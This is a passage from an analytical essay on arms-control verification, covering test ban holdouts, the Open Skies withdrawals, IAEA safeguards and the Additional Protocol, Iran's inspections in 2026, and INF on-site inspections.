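India's objections were mainly about disarmament. During the 1996 talks, it asked for language on eliminating nuclear weapons within a "time-bound framework", according to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*. The nuclear powers refused. India also resented a rule that the treaty could not take effect until India ratified it. It blocked agreement in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly. Two years later India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Pakistan ties its position to India's, while North Korea has stayed out to build weapons. Egypt points to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

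Israel is the clearest case in which inspections matter. Its officials have said they worry about abusive requests for inspections near sensitive sites. They also worry about Israel's standing in the treaty's Middle East and South Asia group, which includes Iran and Syria and chooses that region's council members. But Israel has also cited its neighbours' behaviour, and because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, it has other reasons to avoid being bound by the treaty.

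China's concerns about intrusion shaped the treaty before anyone signed it. In 1996 Chinese negotiators wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the council, or 34 votes. The United States wanted a lower threshold, and the two settled on 30 shortly before the talks ended. China signed but has not ratified, and outsiders generally believe it is waiting for the United States to ratify. The concession may have secured China's signature, but it also weakened the inspections, and American senators later cited that weakness as a reason to reject the treaty.

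Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented the withdrawal as matching the American position, and Russian officials said they would not test unless the United States did. They did not blame inspections or sensors. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations, and Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts were taking part in the Namibia exercise. States rarely give up a treaty's legal commitments while keeping its verification, and Russia's choice to do so suggests that it was not objecting to the monitoring.

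Of the nine states, Israel seems to have substantial concerns about inspections, and China once did. Most of the others are holding out because of rivals or domestic politics, or because they want to keep the option of testing.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia then threatened to resume testing too.

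On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed that finding.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, 720 kilometres away. The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China denied the charge, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

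In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said that they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently identify their cause from the network's data alone. This is compatible with the first statement, in which the agency had said only that nothing looked like a nuclear test.

A rough calculation shows why such a small signal is hard to interpret. For explosions at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists estimate magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to an explosion of about 5 tonnes in solid rock. If a cavity had muffled the explosion seventyfold, as in Mississippi, the same signal could have come from about 380 tonnes. The formula is unreliable for such small events, and the rock at Lop Nur may behave differently.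 But the signal alone could fit a small earthquake, a modest chemical blast, or a decoupled nuclear test of the size the United States alleges.

An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the matter, but it would have faced practical problems. The agency's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, too far for one search area to include both, though locations for such weak signals are imprecise. The United States would also have needed 30 votes to approve the inspection. By 2026 the short-lived gases had decayed, so inspectors would have to look for a cavity or drill for longer-lived traces. Neither the United States nor the country it accused has ratified the treaty, which has helped keep the inspections from taking effect.

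The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026) still described the data as inconclusive and the American accusations as not independently confirmed. In it, Daryl Kimball calls for the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, which he and other campaigners first proposed in 2005. Such measures would work better than the treaty's inspections for very small explosions, because instruments placed beside an experiment can detect explosions that distant seismometers miss. They would also revive concerns about spying, because the nuclear powers use these sites for secret weapons research that the treaty permits.

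By then, the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*). The two governments could arrange such visits without waiting for the other seven holdouts. Resuming tests might hurt the United States more than it helped, since the experts in Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected other countries to follow and use their own tests to learn what American scientists already know.

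## Open Skies and the loss of members after ratification

The Treaty on Open Skies lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory, including military bases. Unlike the nuclear test ban, which still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, the treaty entered into force in 2002. Its two most important members, the United States and Russia, both belonged at the time but had left by the end of 2021.

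The Open Skies treaty does not limit any weapons. Its purpose is openness about military activity, according to *Open Skies*, a history from the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings. Members gave up some secrecy but no forces, so their later disputes cannot have been about deep cuts. The treaty is therefore useful for separating the effects of intrusive verification from those of deep cuts.

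### Why Moscow refused in 1955 and agreed in 1992

At a 1955 conference in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites. Khrushchev rejected the plan as an "espionage plot". The US State Department's Office of the Historian says his refusal continued the Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections in any form.

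The Soviet government had more to lose from the flights than the American one. Anyone could learn much about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while most Soviet bases were secret, so Washington would have learned far more than Moscow from an equal exchange of photographs. Later in the 1950s, Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles that he mostly did not have, and regular flights would have exposed the bluff.

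By the late 1980s both countries were photographing each other from orbit, so aircraft could add much less. The Soviet Union had also accepted on-site inspections under the INF Treaty. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea and, at Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney's suggestion, extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990. By the time governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), American analysts saw little risk in the treaty because Russian satellites could already collect more detailed information.

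Entry into force took almost ten more years. The treaty needed twenty ratifications, including those of its depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and of every state that would have to accept eight or more flights a year. This gave eleven states a veto, compared with 44 under the test ban. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* dates the twentieth ratification to November 2001, when Russia and Belarus completed the required ratifications. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002.

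### One observation flight

In July 2025 a team led by Portugal flew over Bosnia and Herzegovina in a Romanian Antonov An-30. Spain, Romania and the Benelux countries also took part, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets out the rules for such flights.

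Each member must accept a quota of flights every year and may not make more flights than it accepts. The original quotas were 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany and Ukraine, and 2 for Portugal. In the first year's plan, Russia and Belarus had to accept up to 28 flights and could make 26, so neither side could complain that the other was doing all the observing. No member may use more than half of another's quota. For example, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Spain has a quota of four, so no single state can fly over it more than twice a year.

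Portugal had to give Bosnia at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. The Congressional Research Service (2016) pointed out that a host can use this time to suspend sensitive exercises. The host learns the route only after the team lands, at least 24 hours before take-off. A government therefore has about four days to move a secret aircraft into a hangar, but it could not hide an airfield or an army massing on a border. The notice makes the flights much less useful for finding small violations, but they can still warn of large military movements, which is the treaty's purpose.

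The visitors may choose a route over any point in the country. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose changes because of weather, problems at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it may not put any place off limits. If the two cannot agree within eight hours, the visitors may cancel without the flight counting against their quota. They must fly the agreed route in order. Without the host's consent, they may not circle a site or cross their own path, so they cannot linger over a single base.

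Before the flight over Bosnia, local inspectors examined the aircraft and its sensors. The sensors have covers that open only from the outside, which keeps the crew from taking pictures on the way in. The treaty also bans equipment for intercepting radio signals. The host could put two monitors and an interpreter on board a small aircraft like this one. Larger aircraft must also take a monitor for each sensor station. A government that distrusts a visitor's aircraft can insist on providing its own.

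The treaty limits photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, good enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and radar images to three metres. Specialists from any member can help certify that the equipment does not exceed these limits. Sensors must also be commercially available to all members, which keeps technically advanced states from gaining an advantage.

The Antonov flew 711.5 kilometres and took 600 images, mainly of military installations. The team processed the images in Sarajevo, and every participating country received a copy. Crews may not transmit data during a flight. The host country is entitled to a copy of the images, so it knows exactly what the visitors saw, and any other member can buy one.

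Shared images are most valuable to states without good satellites. Former US secretary of state George Shultz, cited by the Congressional Research Service, argued that the flights were most members' only source of timely overhead images. Most members do not own a suitable aircraft, but they can borrow one or join another country's mission. The images also let allies discuss the same evidence without revealing what anyone's secret satellites can do. Members flew more often near Russia's border with Ukraine after the conflict there began in 2014.

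### The disputes over access

Members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* also describes a series of restrictions that began in 2010.

| Year | Restriction | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Russia bars flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia | The two regions are independent states outside the treaty |
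| 2012 | Georgia bans Russian flights over its territory | Russia is violating Georgia's territorial integrity |
| 2014 | Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres | A Polish flight endangered civil aviation |
| 2017 | The United States limits Russian flights over Hawaii and ends overnight stays at two air bases | Russia's own restrictions |
| After the American measures | Russia reduces the number of airfields open to American aircraft | Retaliation |
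| 2019 | Russia refuses a Canadian–American flight over a military exercise | Flight safety |

The Georgian dispute was mainly about the status of Abkhazia and South Ossetia and had little to do with military secrets. Aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of a state outside the treaty. Georgia is a member, so this rule applies to the two regions only if they are separate countries, as Russia has maintained since its 2008 war with Georgia. Accepting the restriction would have meant accepting that claim. Members distribute flight quotas by consensus, and the dispute kept them from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

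Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, is a better example of a dispute over military access. Other members argued that the treaty did not permit Russia's 500-kilometre limit on flights over the region. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometres long, so an aircraft could still fly its length twice. The limit reduced what observers could see but did not hide the region altogether. If other members had accepted it, though, any host could have imposed a similar limit over its own sensitive areas.

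Each retaliation was small compared with leaving the treaty. The American ones may have been meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not succeed. Russia added flights over Alaska and Hawaii to its own complaints, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2021). The treaty's consultative commission could discuss these disputes, but it works by consensus, so a member accused of a violation could block any decision against itself.

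### The American withdrawal

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Members must give six months' notice but need not explain their decision, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. American officials cited the restrictions on flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad. Janes reported that they also complained about a refuelling airfield in Russian-occupied Crimea, which other members could hardly use without seeming to accept Russia's claim to the territory.

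These were real problems, but the State Department had tolerated most of them for years. Its public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 raised serious concerns, but it did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. Other governments shared the concerns, but none thought they justified ending the treaty. Withdrawal ended American flights over all of Russia and could not restore access to a strip of land near Georgia.

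Supporters of withdrawal also thought Russia gained more from the flights than the United States did. They suspected it of photographing American infrastructure that it might want to attack. The Moscow Times (2020) quoted the charge that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty. American satellites could already provide images at least as good as those from the flights.

These two arguments are consistent only if Russia's satellites were much worse than America's, or if its aircraft could collect something that satellites could not. Otherwise, satellite technology made the flights unnecessary for the United States but also made Russian flights fairly harmless. Russia did have fewer imaging satellites, so the position had some basis, but the treaty capped the quality of Russia's pictures and gave the United States a copy of each one.

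European allies replied that few of them had satellites of their own. Satellites also follow fixed orbits, and clouds often block their view, while an aircraft can change its route and fly below the clouds. Twelve European governments, ten of them in NATO, expressed regret at the American decision and promised to continue the flights. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia could still fly over American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

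The claim that satellites made the flights unnecessary is strong if one counts only the pictures that the United States would have collected for itself. It is much weaker as a case against the treaty, because the flights gave allies evidence they could not easily replace, and the United States also benefited from its allies' confidence. Commercial satellites have since made the flights less valuable to those allies. In 2020, though, the treaty's value still depended on flights over the United States and Russia, even though the United States needed the flights less than any other member.

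### The Russian withdrawal

The rule that all members could share images had been one of the treaty's attractions. After the United States withdrew, the rule worried Russia, because American allies could still photograph Russian bases and might pass the images to the United States. The United States would then get the benefits of membership without accepting Russian flights over its own territory.

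Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* recounts that Moscow asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to share the data with the United States. It also wanted assurances that they would allow flights over American bases on their soil. The treaty already reserved the data for members and guaranteed access to all territory, so Russia was partly asking them to confirm existing rules. But on 22 December 2020 it demanded a legally binding answer by 1 January. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

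Russia began its withdrawal procedures in January 2021 but said that it might reconsider if the United States returned. President Biden had criticised the US decision to withdraw, but rejoining would normally have needed a two-thirds Senate vote, and his State Department told allies that returning while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". On 27 May his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December 2021.

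The United States said it left Open Skies because it was getting too little access, while Russia left because it feared the United States would get too much. Hostility between them probably explains much of both decisions. The Trump administration had already abandoned two other arms control agreements, and Russia suspended American inspections of its nuclear arms in 2022.

Even so, Open Skies depended on members repeatedly agreeing to be watched, which ratification could not guarantee. They had to negotiate quotas every autumn, and the host had to open an airfield and approve a route for each flight. A government could therefore reduce its cooperation gradually while remaining a member. The chemical weapons treaty has avoided similar disputes over its challenge inspections only because nobody has requested one. A neutral body with the power to rule on access might have settled the dispute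 over Kaliningrad, though it could hardly have decided whether Abkhazia was a state.

### What remains of the treaty

The treaty still has 32 members, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, so it has lost only 6 per cent of its members. A Belarusian diplomat quoted in BelTA's *MFA* (2025) said that the two withdrawals had removed 80 per cent of the area it covered. Adding up the members' land areas gives a figure closer to 60 per cent, because Canada and Greenland are still included. Nearly a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus.

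Members still fly, using one aircraft each from Germany, Romania and Turkey. The German Federal Foreign Office reports that Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025 and led eight of them, seven over NATO allies. Such flights keep crews trained and equipment working, but Germany presumably learns little about threats to its security by photographing Norway or France.

Belarus has stayed in the treaty but has no observation aircraft of its own. In October 2025, it told the other members that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss leasing it one, and that NATO countries had effectively closed their airspace to it. None of the flights Germany listed for that year went over Belarus.

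## Nuclear safeguards with one membership and several levels of inspection

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept very different levels of inspection, whereas Open Skies gave every member the same right to fly over the others. The NPT also has far more members. Among UN members, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

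The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system of accounting and inspection. Several proposals for an international AI agency are modelled on this system.

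### How industrial countries limited the standard agreement

The duty to admit inspectors fell most heavily on countries with large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, above all West Germany and Japan, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would be exempt. West Germany feared industrial spying, and Japan also wanted terms as good as those of Western Europe, which already had its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom.

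These objections shaped the treaty, which requires that safeguards not hamper economic or technological development. Its preamble endorses checking the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points", an idea that researchers at the West German nuclear centre in Karlsruhe had developed. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors, so that their companies would carry a similar burden. West Germany still waited until 1975 to ratify, and Japan until 1976.

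In 1971, IAEA members agreed on a standard text, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under it, a government declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts. Routine inspections cover only strategic points, the places in a plant where inspectors can measure material as it arrives, moves or leaves. Inspectors usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. The government can reject individual inspectors.

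If a fuel factory receives 1,000 kg of enriched uranium, ships out 940 kg and has 50 kg in store, inspectors will ask about the missing 10 kg. They can do this without learning how the factory shapes its fuel. The agency aims to notice quickly if a state diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, the explosive part of highly enriched uranium. This accounting protects trade secrets well, and it catches diversion as long as all the material is in the accounts to begin with.

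### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. They found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered, despite Iraqi obstruction, that the government had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods. Verdier (2008) reports in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the secret programme employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden for nearly a decade.

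Much of the work took place at sites Iraq had never declared, but some was done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited. These neighboring buildings contained no strategic points, so inspectors had no routine reason to enter them.

The standard agreement allowed "special inspections" of other places if the agency thought a government's information was inadequate. The agency tried this in North Korea in 1993, after its samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision for ten years. So inspectors could sometimes detect a false declaration, but they had no reliable way to investigate further.

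### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It is meant to give assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021).

A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot allow that, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at nearby locations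 or by other means. It may use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A particle of highly enriched uranium from a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel would require an explanation. The agency could already take such samples wherever it had access, and the protocol let it take them in more places.

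With these powers, inspectors could have asked to swab the other buildings at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. They would still have needed a tip or a satellite image to find the remote sites.

### Who accepts which level

The protocol is optional. IAEA members called concluding one "the sovereign decision of any State" in a 2021 resolution quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. By mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force and 144 had a protocol. Of those 144, 138 also had the comprehensive agreement. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia have since brought both agreements into force, and the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna put the number of states with both at 140 in June 2026.

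| Arrangement | States | What the agency can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 140 | Declared material and signs of undeclared work |
| Comprehensive agreement only | About 46 | Mainly declared material |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian plants that the state chooses to offer |
| Agreement on particular items | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the plants and material named in the agreement |

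Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states at the end of 2024. The figure of 46 excludes Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which has added a protocol since then.

After a protocol takes effect, the IAEA still needs time to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA had reached this "broader conclusion" for only 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

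States with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of the comprehensive safeguards agreement by signing a small quantities protocol. This saves the IAEA from sending inspectors to countries with little or nothing to inspect. But under the original version, a government did not have to report what little material it held, and inspectors could not routinely check. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. Fifteen states still had the original version at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, and the agency draws no safeguards conclusions about them. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol only in 2024, after several years of building a research reactor.

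The nuclear-weapon states face lighter inspection for a different reason. They already have bombs, so checking that their civilian uranium stays civilian would prove little. Each state decides which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and the IAEA inspects only a few of them to save money. All five also have Additional Protocols, as the Arms Control Association points out, but with exemptions other states do not get. These arrangements address a commercial complaint about unequal burdens more than a security concern.

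### Why some states refuse the protocol

Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among the most important states without an Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. Algeria had signed one in 2018 but not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

Brazil is the clearest case of a state worried about protecting its secrets. It enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it kept its centrifuges behind screens during inspections to protect their design. Brazil also argues that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking more of others. It adds that it already accepts mutual inspections with Argentina under a system the two countries set up in 1991. Argentina has relied on the same system.

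Egypt cites Israel's absence from the NPT, as it does over the test ban. Saudi Arabia wants to keep the option of enriching uranium, and its crown prince said in 2018 that it would build a bomb if Iran did. India, which stayed out of the NPT, complains that the 1967 cut-off permanently divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. A less intrusive protocol might win over Brazil, but it would not meet the Egyptian or Indian objections.

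### Separate bargains for reluctant states

Verdier treats the NPT as a deal in which the superpowers compensate other states for promising not to build nuclear weapons. The compensation a state requires depends mainly on how badly it wants such weapons to use against a local rival. His model pairs each state with a rival, where *z* is the strength of the rivalry and *c* is the cost of building the bomb. A state that arms alone gains *z* − *c*, and one that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*.

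The superpowers can offer a reward *R* for joining, impose a penalty *D* for staying out, and threaten a punishment *F* for cheating. Inspectors fail to catch a cheat with probability *q*. With some of Verdier's letters changed, two conditions have to hold:

To join: *R* ≥ *z* − *c* − *D*

To comply: *R* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *F*

With invented values of 10 for *z*, 4 for *c* and 2 for *D*, the reward has to be at least 4. A reward of 4 also requires a punishment of at least 8 if inspectors miss half of all cheating, and at least 26 if they miss 80 per cent. When inspections are weak, the superpowers must therefore do more to recruit each member and keep it honest, so they will leave more states out.

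A single treaty offers every state the same terms, so it gives some states more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this, but somebody has to negotiate each one. In Verdier's model, the superpowers usually do best by combining the two. States with mild rivalries join on the general terms, while those with stronger rivalries also get a separate deal. The superpowers penalise the states with the fiercest rivalries for staying out instead of offering them inducements to join.

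Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had few reasons to want a bomb and ratified the treaty quickly. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep American troops in the country. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after American mediation and financial help. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

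Verdier tested the theory against data on when, or whether, 157 countries ratified. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was about 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the ratification rate by 71 per cent. The exception was the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America, whose members ratified more slowly, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to ratify.

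This is decent evidence that security mattered more than inspections in most states' decisions, although superpowers may have chosen to protect countries that were already willing to join. The evidence on inspections is weaker. Verdier finds that states ratified at about half the normal rate between 1977 and 1991, when exporters of nuclear technology had stopped cooperating and inspections were weak, and that ratifications recovered once both improved. But the Cold War and apartheid also ended around then, which could also explain the recovery. South Africa, Argentina and Chile all joined before the Additional Protocol existed, and Brazil joined in 1998 without accepting it, so their membership cannot show that states welcome closer inspection.

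The model also leaves out the secrets a state can lose by being inspected. In the model, a state gives up only the chance to build a bomb, so better monitoring can only widen membership. Coe and Vaynman's model includes this loss of secrets, which has become the centre of the dispute over Iran.

### Iran's inspections in late 2026

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has moved between levels of inspection since. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 under a nuclear deal with six major powers. The deal also gave inspectors access to the workshops that make centrifuges, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. The United States left the deal and restored its sanctions in 2018, and Iran ended the extra access in February 2021. Separate agreements can secure more intrusive inspections than a treaty requires, but this one did not last once one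 side withdrew its concessions.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive agreement for failing to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

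The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites later in 2025, but not to the bombed ones. Iran and the agency agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the board passed a new resolution. Further American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists 22 declared facilities, and by June inspectors had returned only to the three that make up the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went there again in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

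Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel with little military value. The main concern is the 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent before the bombing, which would need little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. This stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency associates with one bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it for about a year and a half.

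Diplomacy has not restored access. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow from a peace memorandum between the United States and Iran. But an Iranian diplomat said inspections of the bombed sites would have to wait for a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). That month the agency's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of the uranium. Russia and China voted against, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026).

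Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said there was no solid guarantee that what inspectors learned "would not be used for further attacks". The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

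Iran's fear is reasonable for a country whose nuclear sites two governments have bombed, but a government hiding material for a bomb would claim the same fear. Managed access is also very hard to apply here. Inspectors can check a centrifuge plant without seeing the centrifuge design, but they cannot confirm where the uranium is without learning what an attacker would want to know. The agency offered to start by examining the Isfahan plant's design in an office in Tehran, which would reveal less, but Iran had not accepted by June.

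Iran could also leave the treaty with three months' notice. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of its parliament were debating this in November. Ten days later RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, quoted a senior member as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership. Withdrawal would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors under the comprehensive agreement.

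### Where the checks are weakest

Optional levels of inspection kept reluctant states from weakening the rules for everyone. If the 1997 protocol had been compulsory for every member, its negotiators would have had to satisfy Brazil, Egypt and Iran, and would probably have produced something much weaker. Instead, it was optional, and 140 states have accepted it, including Germany and Japan, whose companies had done much to limit the original agreement. After twenty years of inspections, those companies' objections about commercial secrecy proved manageable.

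The protocol's coverage of enrichment, the activity that matters most, is less impressive than the count of 140 suggests. At the end of 2024, six states that the NPT bars from having nuclear weapons had enrichment plants, some of them small. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands applied the protocol, while Argentina, Brazil and Iran did not. Many of the 140 have no nuclear industry, so the protocol requires little of them and reveals little.

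The optional system did not cause those gaps, since Brazil or Iran would hardly have accepted more inspection under a uniform one. But it makes a refusal hard to interpret. Brazil can reject the protocol to protect a centrifuge design, but a government with a secret weapons programme can give the same reason. Exporters can try to discourage refusal, as Australia does by selling uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have a protocol. That puts little pressure on Brazil or Iran, which mine and enrich their own uranium.

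## Missile inspections between two rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had far fewer members and far closer inspections than the nuclear safeguards system. Its only original parties were the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave them three years from June 1988 to destroy their existing missiles. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

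Chemical and nuclear inspectors work for international agencies, but INF inspectors had to be citizens of the rival country, and whatever they learned belonged to its government. Harahan notes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the American officers included former military attachés and weapons specialists.

### How the INF inspections worked

The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) reproduces the inspection rights. The team sizes come from the treaty's inspection protocol, in the FAS archive.

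| Inspection | Purpose | When | Largest team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Count missiles and equipment and compare them with the owner's declaration | 30 to 90 days after entry into force | 10 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Throughout the three years | 20 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a base or support site has stopped its missile work | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure | 10 |
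| Short-notice | Check declared and former sites for banned missiles | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five | 10 |
| Permanent monitoring | Check what leaves one missile plant | Day and night for up to 13 years | 30 |

For a short-notice inspection, the team gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing but named the site only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop any banned missiles from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. A challenge inspection under the chemical treaty can take five days to reach the same stage.

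Inspectors had 24 hours at the site, or up to 32 if the host agreed. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They could only measure smaller ones from outside, so the host could keep most of its other equipment closed. The host took all the photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

The quotas allowed each side 185 short-notice visits over 13 years. Richter counts 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones, so at 20 visits a year American inspectors could visit the average Soviet site about once every seven years. They had no right to search undeclared sites.

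The sites were in nine countries because both superpowers kept missiles on their allies' territory. The United States therefore needed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to let Soviet inspectors in. These allies had to host inspections without becoming parties to the treaty.

### Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. A satellite could hardly have detected that 20-centimetre difference inside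 a closed canister.

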